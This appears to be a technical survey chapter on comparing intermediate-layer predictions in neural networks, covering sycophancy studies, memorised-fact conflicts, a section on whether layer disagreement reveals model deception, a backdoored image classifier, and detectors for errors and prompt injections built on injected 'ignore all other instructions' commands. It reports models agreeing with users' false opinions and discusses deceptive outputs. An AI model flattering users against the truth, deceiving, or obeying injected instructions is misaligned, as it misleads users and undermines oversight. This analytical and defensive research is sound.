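Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user at the expense of the truth, seems like an obvious case of one answer overriding another. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) describe it that way in *When Truth Is Overridden*. They gave seven models multiple-choice questions from MMLU, either alone or after an opinion such as "I believe the right answer is B", where the suggested option was always wrong. The models chose the suggested option 63.7% of the time on average.

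To find out where the preference arises, Wang and colleagues read the logits of the four options at each layer with the logit lens. They rescaled them to a decision score, which is 0 for the option with the lowest logit, $l_{\text{low}}$, and 1 for the option with the highest, $l_{\text{high}}$:

$$\mathrm{DS}(x)=\frac{l_x-l_{\text{low}}}{l_{\text{high}}-l_{\text{low}}}.$$

(The published formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) In Llama 3.1 8B, neither the correct option nor the one the user suggested stood out in the first ten layers. Between layers 16 and 19, the model came to prefer the correct option when the question was plain and the user's option when the question included the user's opinion. In the second case, the user's option became dominant at around layer 19.

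When the prompt included the user's opinion, however, the correct option never built up a strong lead at any layer. Wang and colleagues note this and conclude that the opinion prevents the factual preference from emerging. The correct answer appeared in a separate run on a different prompt. In the run that ended in agreement with the user, the later layers had no established answer to replace, so this is a difference between prompts, not a disagreement between layers.

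The decision score also does not reflect how confident a layer is. Logits of 2.00, 2.01, 2.02 and 2.03 receive the same scores as logits of 2, 5, 8 and 11, although the four options are almost equally likely in the first case and the best one has 95% of their combined probability in the second.

Wang and colleagues also computed a KL divergence, but between the plain prompt and the opinion prompt at the same layer. It stayed close to zero through the early and middle layers and peaked at around layer 23, later than the switch in preference. They interpret the delay as a second stage in which the model's internal representation shifts more deeply. A simpler explanation may be that the option letters only become likely in the later layers. If two letters have only 2% of the probability between them, a swap from 1.5% and 0.5% to 0.5% and 1.5% adds about 0.01 nats to the divergence. If they have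 all of the probability, the equivalent swap from 75% and 25% to 25% and 75% adds about 0.55 nats.

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, trained a tuned lens for each of three models and tracked the logit difference between the model's unprompted answer and the one the prompt suggested. In Qwen 2.5 7B, without a suggestion, the difference stayed near zero in the early and middle layers, then rose sharply in favour of the unprompted answer. With a suggestion, it favoured the suggested answer by the last layer. A tuned lens might miss an early preference because it is trained to predict the final output, and the logit lens might misrepresent one. Neither method found an early, well-supported correct answer, which makes it less likely that one was there.

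Many of the answers that models abandon may not have been firm. When Llama 3.1 8B had to answer directly, it switched to the user's suggestion on 51% of the objective questions it had originally answered correctly and 73% of those it had answered wrongly. Feng and colleagues suggest that models yield more easily when they lack confidence. They also found that a model's leaning could change while it wrote out its reasoning. A score that compares layers at a single token position does not measure this change, because it happens across positions.

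Results for one model or one kind of sycophancy may not hold for others. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compared agreement on factual questions with agreement on matters of opinion. Gemma-3-12B-IT's representations of the two were more unified than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's.

### Conflicting memorized facts

A conflict can also come from the training data, without any misleading prompt. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) invented 2,000 people and wrote a short biography of each. For half of them, they added a second biography with a different university or employer. They trained one copy of GPT-2 XL on all the biographies and another on a set with only one biography per person. They then asked both copies to complete prompts about the people with two biographies, for example by naming a university.

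This design is unusually well controlled, because the two models see the same prompt and differ only in what they have learned. Pham and colleagues read out every layer from 21 upwards with the logit lens. The entropy of the prediction fell similarly in both models until layer 40 of 48. It then kept falling towards zero in the clean model but rose towards 1 in the other. (If the unit is bits, 1 is the entropy of an even split between two answers.) The KL divergence from the final distribution was largely similar in the two models, and they found it less informative. The three other models they tested, from the Qwen, Llama and OPT families, showed the same pattern.

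The divergence can miss such a conflict because it compares each layer with the model's own final distribution. Suppose a middle layer of the clean model gives its one university a probability of 1/2 and the final layer gives it 1, so the divergence is 1 bit. Suppose the same layer of the conflicted model gives each of two universities 1/4 and the final layer gives each 1/2. The divergence is again 1 bit, although the clean model ends up certain and the conflicted model evenly split. The conflict is in the final distribution itself, so two stored facts can compete without any layer disagreeing with another.

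Entropy is also an imperfect sign of conflict, because a model's final layers can flatten a distribution for other reasons, as the entropy neurons do. The rise in entropy was evidence of a conflict here only because the clean model showed no such rise on the same prompts.

Pham and colleagues tested where the competition takes place by copying the output of one attention block at a time from the clean model into the conflicted one and counting how often the answer flipped to the other fact. The block that flipped the most answers was always among the last few layers. It flipped 21% of answers in GPT-2 XL and between 59% and 67% in the other three models. The rates dropped to between 14% and 43% with facts from a dataset of real-world conflicts.

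Another method amplified the 30 attention heads that most favoured the desired fact by a factor of five, and flipped between 84% and 99% of the answers about invented people. This shows that these heads can control the answer. It is less clear how much they affect it in normal operation, because a fivefold amplification is a large intervention, and even a small one is enough to change which answer ranks first when two are nearly tied. Pham and colleagues did compare the selected heads with random ones in their patching experiments on real-world conflicts, and the random heads always did worse.

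### Better predictions before the last layer

A final distribution can be less accurate than the information in earlier layers allows, even without a rival answer. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* tests this with sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models. Predicting the next letter as well as possible requires tracking the belief state, the probability of each hidden state given the letters so far. The researchers trained linear probes, simple formulas that estimate a quantity from a vector, to recover the belief state from the layers of six open language models.

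The probes explained between 83% and 99% of the variance at the best layer, depending on the model and the process. This share was typically high from the early-to-middle layers onwards. When the researchers moved the vector to an unrelated belief state, the model's predictions became much worse, so the model uses this information.

As mentioned earlier, tuned lenses at intermediate layers usually predict these sequences better than the model's own output does. Contrary to the earlier description, the researchers trained these lenses on the true next-letter probabilities, whereas standard tuned lenses are trained on the model's final output. Their success shows that the vectors at those layers contain enough information for a better prediction, but not that an ordinary readout of an earlier layer would beat the final one.

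A model's final prediction can be worse than a middle layer's without the two disagreeing. Suppose the true probabilities of two letters are 0.7 and 0.3. A lens recovers these values from a middle layer, but the model outputs 0.6 and 0.4. Both distributions give the first letter the higher probability, and the divergence between them is only about 0.02 nats.

### English in the middle layers

Some readouts show a specific, confident and lasting alternative that does not compete with the final answer. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) prompted Llama 2 models to translate single words into Chinese, after four worked examples. For the French word "fleur", the final layer ranked the correct Chinese word, "花", first, but the logit lens showed its English equivalent, "flower", at intermediate layers.

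In the largest model, with 80 layers, the readout was nearly uniform up to layer 40, with an entropy of about 14 bits. From layer 41 to 70 the entropy was only 1 to 2 bits, and the English word was more probable than the Chinese one. In the last ten layers, the Chinese word was more probable. The pattern was similar in the smaller models and in translations into German, French and Russian. Based on the readout alone, this would be a clear case of disagreement, because the readout confidently favors one answer for thirty layers and then favors another.

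But "flower" and "花" are the same answer in two languages. Wendler and colleagues argue that the middle layers represent the concept of a flower, and that the English word ranks first because about 90% of the model's training text was English, which places English words closer to the concept. They support this by estimating how much of a layer's vector lies in directions that affect the readout, on a scale where 100% is the value for a typical token's own vector. The estimate was about 20% until layer 70 and rose to 30% as the Chinese word replaced the English one. Most of the middle-layer vector therefore holds information that the logit lens does not display, possibly including the target language.

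Merging tokens with the same meaning before computing the divergence avoids counting a difference in word choice as disagreement. Suppose a middle layer gives "flower" 0.8, "花" 0.1 and everything else 0.1, and the final layer gives them 0.02, 0.95 and 0.03. If "everything else" counts as one token, the divergence is about 2.03 nats, and merging the two words into one entry reduces it to about 0.04. Merging requires a list of equivalent answers, which is feasible for a translation exercise but much harder for free text.

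A tuned lens would probably remove the English phase as well, which is why Wendler and colleagues decided against using one. A baseline from other translation prompts would also help remove it, because it appears on nearly all of them.

Removing the direction for "flower" could distinguish between the two interpretations. It should make "花" less likely if the middle layers represent the concept, and more likely if English and Chinese words are competing. Showing only that the removal changes the output would not be enough to tell which interpretation is right.

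### Why disagreement does not show deception

When an internal state points to the truth and the output is false, it is tempting to say that the model is lying. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, examined this idea. (This is Kevin Liu, not the Ming Liu who wrote *In-Context Fixation*.) They compared two ways of getting an answer from GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. One was to query the model, that is, to read the probabilities of the possible answers from its output. The other was to train a linear probe on the model's last-layer vector to judge whether an answer was correct. They distinguish three ways in which the two can differ:

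- **Confabulation:** the output is confident and wrong, and the probe is uncertain.
- **Deception:** the output is confidently wrong, and the probe is confidently right.
- **Heterogeneity:** the output and the probe are each more accurate on different questions.

On two of the three datasets, confident contradictions between the probe and the output were rare. In most mismatches, at least one of the two was uncertain. On SciQ, a set of science questions, GPT-J's output was right 84.1% of the time and the probe 88.6%, but a weighted average of the two reached 90.5%. This gain suggests that the output contained useful information the probe missed, and that the mismatches were not just cases where the probe was right and the output wrong.

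Only CREAK, a collection of true and false statements about everyday facts, produced many cases in the deception category, and the probe also made many errors on it. GPT-J's output on CREAK was right 50.4% of the time, which is no better than guessing, and Liu and colleagues think a better prompt would probably change the result. Some of the apparent deception may therefore come from a question format that the model handled badly. The probe also had an advantage because it learned from labelled examples of the task, while the model answered without any.

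Liu and colleagues put "deception" in quotation marks and say they use the word only to match earlier work. They consider a case in this category necessary, but not sufficient, for a model to believe one thing and say another. Human deception also involves a view of what another person believes, which they do not think the models they studied can form. Those models are old, so the figures don't show how often current models deceive, but the distinctions do not depend on the models' age.

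Their probe and their output both come from the last layer, so their results do not measure disagreement between layers, but the same categories can be applied to a comparison of layers. An undecided middle layer followed by a confident false answer resembles confabulation. If the middle layers do better on some questions and the final layer on others, that is heterogeneity. Only a confident correct answer that later layers replace with a confident false one would belong in the deception category, and even then the cause can be harmless. For example, when a prompt contains false demonstrations, attention heads copy labels from it, and the model may be doing what the prompt seems to ask for rather than deceiving anyone.

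A model can also deceive without any disagreement between its layers, so a low divergence is not evidence of honesty. The intermediate readouts show candidates for the next token. If a model settled on a false statement early in its computation, or several sentences before, the false answer could lead in every layer with a meaningful readout. The sycophancy experiments come close to this, since the models gave false answers and the correct answer never had a strong lead.

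## Using layer divergence to detect errors and abnormal inputs

A divergence score can help detect errors and abnormal inputs even if nobody knows why the layers diverge. It only has to differ reliably between normal cases and cases of interest, such as wrong answers or tampered prompts. Researchers often measure this with the AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen case of interest above a randomly chosen normal one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means perfect separation.

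A high AUROC does not show that comparing layers was necessary. The final distribution alone can help predict errors, because a model is usually wrong more often when it gives its top-1 token a probability of 0.3 than when it gives it 0.95. Someone with access to the model's vectors can also train a probe to predict errors directly. A layer comparison is worth using only if it beats these methods or improves them in combination, preferably on tasks and models not used to develop it.

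### Confusion in image classifiers

Researchers tried this on image classifiers before the logit lens existed. In *Shallow-Deep Networks*, Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018) attached six small classifiers to a network, at points between 15% and 90% of its total computation. Each classifier converts the intermediate results at its depth into probabilities for the image classes. In their main example, they froze the weights of a trained network, VGG-16, and trained only the attached classifiers. VGG-16 sorts the small photographs of the Tiny ImageNet dataset into 200 classes with 59% accuracy.

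The attached classifiers learned from the correct labels, whereas a tuned lens learns to match the model's own output, so the classifiers can be right where the final layer is wrong. For about 16% of all images, at least one internal classifier named the right class but the network's final answer was wrong. Some of these hits must be luck, since the six internal classifiers add six chances to guess correctly. The correct internal predictions on these images had an average confidence of only about 0.3, versus about 0.6 for other correct predictions, so many of them would not count as well-supported answers that later layers replaced.

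To detect errors without knowing the right label, Kaya and colleagues defined a confusion score. It adds up the absolute differences between the final probabilities $P$ and those of each internal classifier $Q_i$:

$$\text{confusion}=\sum_{i=1}^{6}\sum_k\big|P(k)-Q_i(k)\big|.$$

Each classifier contributes between 0 and 2, so no single one can dominate the sum as it could with KL divergence. From this score they then subtracted the mean score of the training images and divided by the standard deviation. On test images, the normalized score averaged −0.29 for correct predictions and 0.71 for wrong ones.

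They compared this with the network's final confidence, which averaged 0.93 when it was right and 0.71 when it was wrong. Of the 4,135 misclassified images, 5.5% had a lower confusion score than the average correct prediction, while 24% had a higher confidence. The average is not an equally strict threshold for both scores, so this comparison may unfairly favour the confusion score. Confidence cannot exceed 1, and a few correct predictions with low confidence pull its average down. If 30% of correct predictions fell below the average confidence and 50% lay above the average confusion score, the false-alarm rates (the share of normal cases flagged) would be 30% and 50%. The detector with more false alarms would naturally miss fewer errors. An AUROC for each score would have avoided this problem, but the paper does not give one.

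The error-detection result also comes from one network and one dataset. The internal classifiers were trained on 100,000 labelled images, so the score is more like the output of a trained probe than something the network produces without extra training.

Kaya and colleagues also examined a network with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into it. This network classified ordinary images normally but answered "dog" whenever a small white square appeared in the corner. On images with the square, the fourth internal classifier was right 87% of the time, the fifth 76%, the sixth 38% and the final layer 12%. The backdoor caused this late change from right to wrong answers. Stopping at the first prediction with a confidence above 0.8 raised accuracy on these images to 84%. They did not test whether the confusion score could identify the tampered images, but it might, given this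 pattern.

### Agreement with the stated answer

In 2024, Xie, Guo and colleagues, in *Calibrating Reasoning in Language Models with Internal Consistency*, applied a similar idea to language models. They measured the share of earlier layers whose logit-lens answer $\hat y_l$ matches the final answer $\hat y_L$:

$$\text{internal consistency}=\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{l=1}^{L-1}\mathbf{1}\{\hat y_l=\hat y_L\}.$$

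Xie and colleagues had four models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families write out their reasoning on true-or-false questions from four datasets, then compared the layers at the token that gave the answer. Wrong answers had lower internal consistency on average. In one logic puzzle about invented creatures, a correct line of reasoning by Mistral 7B had an internal consistency of 0.875, and an incorrect one had 0.656. The relationship may not hold for every score and task, since Chen and colleagues found that revision in late layers goes with correct answers in long reasoning.

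The raw readouts were too biased to use directly. On one dataset, the second-to-last layer of Llama 2 7B gave "True" a probability above 90% regardless of the question. Like Halawi and colleagues, they corrected for this with a median cutoff at each layer, so that every layer answered "True" about half the time. This suits a test set with equal numbers of true and false statements, but it would introduce errors if most of the statements were true. A monitor that checks one prompt at a time would also have to take its cutoffs from earlier prompts.

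Xie and colleagues then tested whether internal consistency could improve voting among a model's answers. Each model answered every question 40 times, and they weighted the votes equally, in proportion to internal consistency, or in proportion to a margin. The margin is the difference between the two highest probabilities in the final distribution, so it needs no intermediate layers. The table shows the average accuracy over the four datasets, in percent. In each cell, the left number is for ordinary step-by-step reasoning and the right number is for prompts that split the question into simpler ones.

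| Model | Equal votes | Weighted by final-layer margin | Weighted by internal consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 61.8 / 69.8 | 62.2 / 70.3 | 62.4 / 71.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 68.9 / 79.1 | 69.9 / 79.6 | 70.6 / 79.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 74.6 / 78.4 | 74.9 / 79.2 | 76.1 / 79.1 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 79.6 / 83.1 | 80.1 / 83.6 | 80.6 / 83.2 |

With step-by-step reasoning, internal consistency outperformed the margin by 0.2 to 1.2 percentage points. With the other prompts, it did better in one comparison and worse in three, and the average difference was zero. The earlier layers therefore added little to the information in the final distribution.

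A version with a separate weight for each layer, learned from 500 held-out examples, did better, beating the margin by 0.8 to 3.1 points for every model and both kinds of prompt. Weights learned on the puzzles about invented creatures worked almost as well on the other three datasets as weights learned on those datasets, which suggests that the pattern carries over to new tasks. However, the margin had no learned weights, so some of the advantage may come from the training and not from the earlier layers. Xie and colleagues did not try the weights from one model on another.

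### Final confidence in disguise

Brothers and colleagues scored GPT-2 XL's idiom completions by the negative log-probability of the model's top-1 token, which separated correct from incorrect completions with an AUROC of 0.92. That is a strong result for a score that takes so little compute, but they measured it at the last layer, where it depends only on the final distribution. It therefore measures the model's final confidence, not disagreement between layers. The score averaged 0.43 for correct completions and 1.91 for incorrect ones, equivalent to probabilities of about 0.65 and 0.15. The KL divergence from the final distribution is always zero at the last layer, so it could not have separated the two groups.

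At an earlier layer, the score is a sum of two parts:

$$-\ln Q(\hat y)=-\ln P(\hat y)+\ln\frac{P(\hat y)}{Q(\hat y)}.$$

The term $-\ln P(\hat y)$ again depends only on the final confidence, and only the log ratio compares the layers. Brothers and colleagues plotted the score at every layer and found that correct and incorrect completions also differed at earlier layers. But the score at every layer includes the confidence term, so the plots cannot show whether the log ratio contributes to the difference. Testing this would require comparing correct and incorrect completions with the same final confidence.

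Open-ended prompts such as the single word "a" get high scores and are nearly impossible to complete correctly, which probably raises the AUROC. The score also fails on some of these prompts, such as "never", which the model correctly completed with "mind" at a probability of only about 3%. Brothers and colleagues point out that the score would miss a confident wrong answer. They tested one model on one set of 330 idioms and left other models and datasets to future work.

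### Why one group abandoned KL divergence

In *Sampling-Free Uncertainty Quantification via Hidden State Dynamics in Language Models* (AAAI 2026), Bu, Zou and colleagues first measured the KL divergence between each layer's distribution and the final layer's. The divergence generally fell with depth, but the curves for individual tokens were highly irregular. The researchers attributed this irregularity to the mismatch between intermediate vectors and the output stage, and rejected trained lenses because of the extra computation.

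They used the cosine similarity between each layer's vector and the last layer's vector instead. Their method finds the layer at which the similarity curve bends most sharply, then measures how stable the curve is before the bend and how steeply it rises afterwards. A score combining these two measurements distinguished correct from incorrect answers with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.84, for six Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on four question-answering datasets. It beat every baseline in all 24 combinations of model and dataset, by less than 0.01 in some cases and almost 0.07 in others. The baselines included the entropy of the model's predictions and semantic entropy, which requires several sampled answers and measures how much their meanings vary.

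The comparison includes no trained probe and, more importantly, no detector based on KL divergence. The only evidence against KL is therefore a plot of nine tokens. Irregular KL curves make it hard to find a bend, but KL averaged over layers or tokens could still separate right answers from wrong ones. The cosine measure also compares vectors rather than predictions, so its success does not show that the layers favoured different answers.

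The result for Qwen 7B on the CoQA dataset is puzzling because the stability and steepness measures had AUROCs of 0.51 and 0.47 on their own but 0.77 together. Two scores that are useless separately can work in combination if their errors cancel, but the paper does not show that this happened.

The same formula worked for all six models without a trained classifier, which is better evidence of generality than most detectors have. However, AUROC is calculated without choosing a threshold, so it does not show whether a single threshold would work for all six.

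### Divergence against entropy

*TriLens* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026), which detects wrong answers, provides the most direct test of whether divergence adds anything to simpler measures. It applies the logit lens at every layer to the output of the attention block, the output of the feed-forward block, and the residual stream. It records only the entropy of each readout, which gives 96 numbers for a model with 32 layers, and trains a small neural network to classify answers from these numbers.

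They tested it on Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B with four question-answering datasets, using 10,000 examples from each, half of them wrong. The AUROC ranged from 0.81 to 0.94. In all twelve combinations of model and dataset, this was higher than the AUROC for the entropy of the model's output, which ranged from 0.59 to 0.74 without training. In eleven, it was also higher than the AUROC for a trained probe on the model's vectors.

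Yang and colleagues then replaced the entropies with the JSD between each layer's distribution and the final one. The table gives the AUROCs with a linear classifier. They do not name the model used for the JSD results, but the entropy results next to them match those for Llama-3-8B almost exactly.

| Dataset | JSD from the final layer | Entropy of the residual stream | All three entropies | All three entropies and JSD |
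|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| HotpotQA | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| TriviaQA | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

The paper compares the JSD with all three entropies, which favors entropy because the JSD uses only the residual stream. A fairer comparison is with the entropy of the residual stream alone. With the linear classifier, this entropy did clearly better than the JSD on three datasets and equally well on TriviaQA. With the neural network, the JSD was slightly ahead on TriviaQA, at 0.87 against 0.85.

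Using only the JSD, the neural network reached an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.89, and beat the trained probe for Llama-3-8B on all four datasets. But adding the JSD to a classifier that already had the entropies changed the AUROC by less than 0.001 on average.

Unlike entropy, the JSD can distinguish a layer that is confident in the final answer from one that is equally confident in a different answer. If wrong answers often arose when later layers replaced an earlier layer's confident prediction, the JSD should have added information that entropy lacks. In these datasets, uncertainty within the layers was probably more informative than disagreement between them. Yang and colleagues similarly attribute the JSD's low score on HaluEval to the intermediate layers having already converged on the final prediction, which left the JSD close to zero for both right and wrong answers.

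For HaluEval and SQuAD 2.0, Yang and colleagues used the labels supplied with the datasets, so the models were apparently given existing answers instead of writing their own. A classifier could then learn how the wrong answers in a dataset are worded. For Gemma on HaluEval, the most informative single layer was the second of 42. The logit lens is very unlikely to show a developed prediction that early, so the entropy there probably reflects properties of the text.

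Tests on other datasets partly answer this concern. When Yang and colleagues trained the classifier on one dataset and tested it on another, its average AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.85. The trained probe's fell from 0.78 to 0.68. They did not include the JSD in this test, and they trained a separate classifier for each model. Using one model's classifier on another would not be straightforward, because Qwen2.5-7B produces 84 entropies and Gemma-2-9B produces 126.

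### KL divergence without token predictions

A detector can use KL divergence between layers without comparing the layers' predictions. In *Between the Layers Lies the Truth*, Badash, Belinkov and Freiman (2026) apply the softmax directly to each layer's vector. For Llama-3.1-8B, this gives a distribution over 4,096 hidden units instead of the tokens of the vocabulary. They compute the KL divergence between every ordered pair of layers and train a set of decision trees to predict from the resulting 32 by 32 table whether the model's answer is correct.

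The divergence between hidden units can be large even when the token predictions are identical. Suppose a vector has three entries, and the output matrix uses the first as the logit for Rome, the second as the logit for Paris, and ignores the third. Without normalization, the vectors (2, 0, 0) and (2, 0, 5) give the same probabilities for the two cities. But a softmax over all three entries gives about (0.79, 0.11, 0.11) for the first vector and (0.05, 0.01, 0.95) for the second, with a KL divergence of about 2.3 nats. A high value in the table therefore means that the layers' activity differs, but the layers may still predict the same answer.

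Badash and colleagues compared their detector with a linear probe on the model's vectors, using three models and tasks ranging from trivia to sentiment analysis. They measured performance by the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarizes the share of flagged cases that are real at each level of sensitivity. When training and test questions came from the same dataset, the detector scored 1.4 to 1.8 percentage points below the probe, depending on the model. On datasets that neither method was trained on, the detector scored 1.0 to 2.9 points above the probe.

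This advantage on unseen tasks is real but small, and both methods can lose much of their accuracy on such tasks. On HotpotQA questions with Mistral 7B, the layer comparison scored 73% after training on HotpotQA and 59% after training on film reviews.

They also trained both detectors on Qwen3-14B at full precision and tested them on a version with weights compressed to 4 bits. The layer comparison scored 82% on average and the probe 80%. The layer comparison also scored higher for the accuracy of its predicted probabilities, averaging 0.37 against the probe's 0.32, but this result is harder to interpret. The paper reports 1 minus the mean squared error, so a detector that always predicted a 50% chance of being correct would score 0.75. Either both detectors gave very poor probabilities on the compressed model, or the paper has mislabelled the scores.

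Badash and colleagues left the entropy of the final distribution out of their experiments because they consider such measures unreliable when the data change. As a result, we cannot tell from the results whether comparing layers works better than using entropy. Each model had its own classifiers. The most useful pairs of layers were close together for Mistral 7B but often far apart for Qwen3-14B, so a classifier trained on one model may not suit another.

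### Detecting prompt injections

A prompt injection is text inserted into a model's input to make it ignore its original instructions. Belrose and colleagues tested whether the tuned lens could detect one. They gave Pythia 12B multiple-choice questions from nine tasks, with and without an added command to ignore all other instructions and print a particular wrong answer.

Their features were the log-probabilities of every answer option at each layer, not KL values. When there were only two options, they used the difference between the two log-probabilities. They passed these layer-by-layer trajectories to two standard methods for finding outliers. An isolation forest measures how easily random splits of the data separate one point from the rest, and the local outlier factor compares the density of data around a point with the density around its neighbours. They fitted both methods only to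 normal prompts, so neither could adapt to the attack.

As a baseline, Belrose and colleagues used a variant of the Mahalanobis distance. It measures how far a prompt's middle-layer vector is from those of normal prompts, adjusting for how much normal vectors vary in each direction. It doesn't use a lens or compare layers. The table gives the AUROCs, using the local outlier factor for both lenses.

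| Task | Tuned lens | Logit lens | Distance at the middle layer | Accuracy without and with the injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 72.8%, 31.7% |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 43.5%, 24.7% |
| BoolQ | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 67.1%, 0.0% |
| MC TACO | 0.68 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.40, 0.06 (F1 score) |
| MNLI | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 54.3%, 0.0% |
| QNLI | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 54.3%, 0.0% |
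| QQP | 1.00 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 60.7%, 6.5% |
| SciQ | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 95.5%, 62.6% |
| SST-2 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 82.9%, 49.1% |

With the tuned lens, detection was perfect or nearly perfect on five tasks. It was much weaker on the two ARC tasks, where the isolation forest scored 0.59 and 0.71. The distance baseline matched the tuned lens on those five tasks and did much better on MC TACO. The tuned lens clearly beat the baseline only on ARC-Challenge, where the logit lens did almost as well. Belrose and colleagues suspect that combining the trajectories with the distance would improve detection, but they did not test this.

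On most of the five tasks with near-perfect detection, the injection also reduced the model's accuracy to zero or close to it. Detecting an attack that has completely changed the model's answers is useful, but the last layer's distribution might have been enough to detect it. The experiment does not include an outlier detector that uses only the last layer's log-probabilities, so the contribution of the earlier layers is unknown.

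The experiment also lacks a harmless control. Every injected prompt contained the same message, with only the wrong answer changed, and no normal prompt contained an extra instruction. The detector may therefore have responded to the unusual addition rather than the attack. Adding a harmless request of similar length to normal prompts, such as a request to answer in lower case, would show whether the detector can distinguish attacks from other added instructions.

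A KL score might not reproduce these results, because an abnormal trajectory can have a low divergence. Suppose the injected message makes the model assign 99% probability to option C from layer 15 to the end. The divergence between each of these layers and the final one is then close to zero. But if the model still divides the probability evenly among the options at layer 15 on normal prompts, the log-probabilities at that layer will look highly unusual.

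The detectors were not trained on examples of the attack, which makes the test more realistic than if they had been. However, Belrose and colleagues tested only one model and one wording of the attack, and fitted a separate detector for each task. They did not test whether a detector fitted to normal questions from one task would flag normal questions from another as attacks. A system that handles many kinds of requests would face this problem constantly. If real attacks are rare, even a small false-alarm rate could produce more false alarms than detections.

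## What late settling says about reasoning

The number of layers it takes for a prediction to settle varies widely from token to token. In image classifiers, predictions that settle late are more often wrong. In language models that write out long chains of reasoning, Chen and colleagues found that responses with a larger share of late-settling tokens were more often right. Both results may hold, because the image classifier result is about single predictions rather than whole responses.

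### Depth as a sign of difficulty

In *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021) introduced the idea for image classifiers and called it prediction depth. At each layer of a trained network, they found the 30 training images whose vectors were closest to a given image's vector and took the most common class among them. The image's prediction depth is the earliest layer at which that class matches the network's final answer and continues to match it in every later layer. Typical images of a class had lower depths than confusing or mislabelled ones. Across three network designs and four datasets, networks also learned low-depth images earlier in training and classified them more accurately.

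"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" reports the same link between settling depth and learning order in Pythia 12B, using 143 copies of the model saved during training. For each multiple-choice question, it compares the training step after which the model's answer stopped changing with the layer after which the tuned lens's top answer stopped changing. The rank correlation between the two was positive on all eleven reported tasks, ranging from 0.16 to 0.66. With the logit lens, the correlation was lower on eight of the tasks and negative on two, so settling depth depends on the lens as well as the model.

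A late change can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. Baldock and colleagues picked 100 small photographs that had a low depth when the network had trained on them and a high depth when it had not. Without training on them, the network classified 25% correctly, but the vote at the fourth layer was right for 98%. The selection probably accounts for much of this gap. A low depth in training usually means that an image's neighbours in the early layers already shared its label, so an early vote was likely to succeed. Nobody could pick out these images in advance without the labels.

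### Three rules for settling

Two of the rules compare the JSD with a threshold, here 0.5. The first-dip rule ignores any later rise, so it doesn't detect when the model drops an answer and then restores it. The other rule requires the JSD to stay below the threshold.

Chen and colleagues use the first-dip rule, which is the more lenient of the two, although they describe it as a strict notion of settling. It is more lenient because the first dip can never come later than the layer from which the divergence stays low.

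The third rule, a stable top-1 token, can disagree with both threshold rules. Suppose the final distribution gives Rome a probability of 1, and an earlier layer gives Rome 0.3 and Paris 0.7. The JSD is about 0.49 bits, so both threshold rules can count the token as settled while Paris is well ahead. If a layer instead gives Rome 0.2 and spreads the rest thinly over thousands of tokens, Rome is already the top-1 token, but the JSD is about 0.61 bits and the threshold rules would not yet count the token as settled. The top-1 rule is therefore the best of the three for finding a rival answer that later layers replace, although near-ties can make the top-1 token switch for trivial reasons.

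These examples assume that the threshold of 0.5 is in bits. Chen and colleagues do not state the unit, but they also tried a threshold of 0.75. If the unit were nats, every token would have settled at the first layer under that threshold, because the JSD never exceeds 0.69 nats.

### The deep-thinking ratio

Chen and colleagues call a token "deep-thinking" if its settling depth $c_t$ lies in roughly the last 15% of the layers. The deep-thinking ratio of a response with $T$ tokens is the share of such tokens:

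$$\text{ratio}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}\big[c_t\ge\lceil\rho L\rceil\big],\qquad \rho=0.85.$$

In GPT-OSS-120B, which has 36 layers, this means layers 31 to 36.

The study tested eight variants of reasoning models. Six were OpenAI's open models GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, each at a low, medium and high reasoning level. The others were Qwen3-30B-Thinking and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's responses. The questions came from the mathematics competitions AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025, and from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Each model answered every question 25 times. For each of the 32 combinations of model and benchmark, the study sorted the responses by ratio into five equal bins and computed the correlation between ratio and accuracy across the bins.

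The correlation averaged 0.687 and was negative in only two of the 32 combinations. Self-certainty, the best confidence baseline, averaged 0.605. It is the KL divergence of the final distribution from a uniform one, so it needs no intermediate layers. Ranking responses by length, shortest first, averaged 0.594. The ratio beat each of these two methods in 20 combinations.

Binning makes such correlations look stronger than the relationship between individual responses. If accuracy in five evenly spaced bins were 60%, 61%, 62%, 63% and 64%, the correlation would be exactly 1, but a detector that ranked responses by bin would have an AUROC of only about 0.52. With only five points, a correlation at least as far from zero as 0.687 would also arise about one time in five even if there were no real relationship. The positive sign in 30 of 32 combinations is much better evidence than any single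 value, although the combinations are not independent because they share questions and models.

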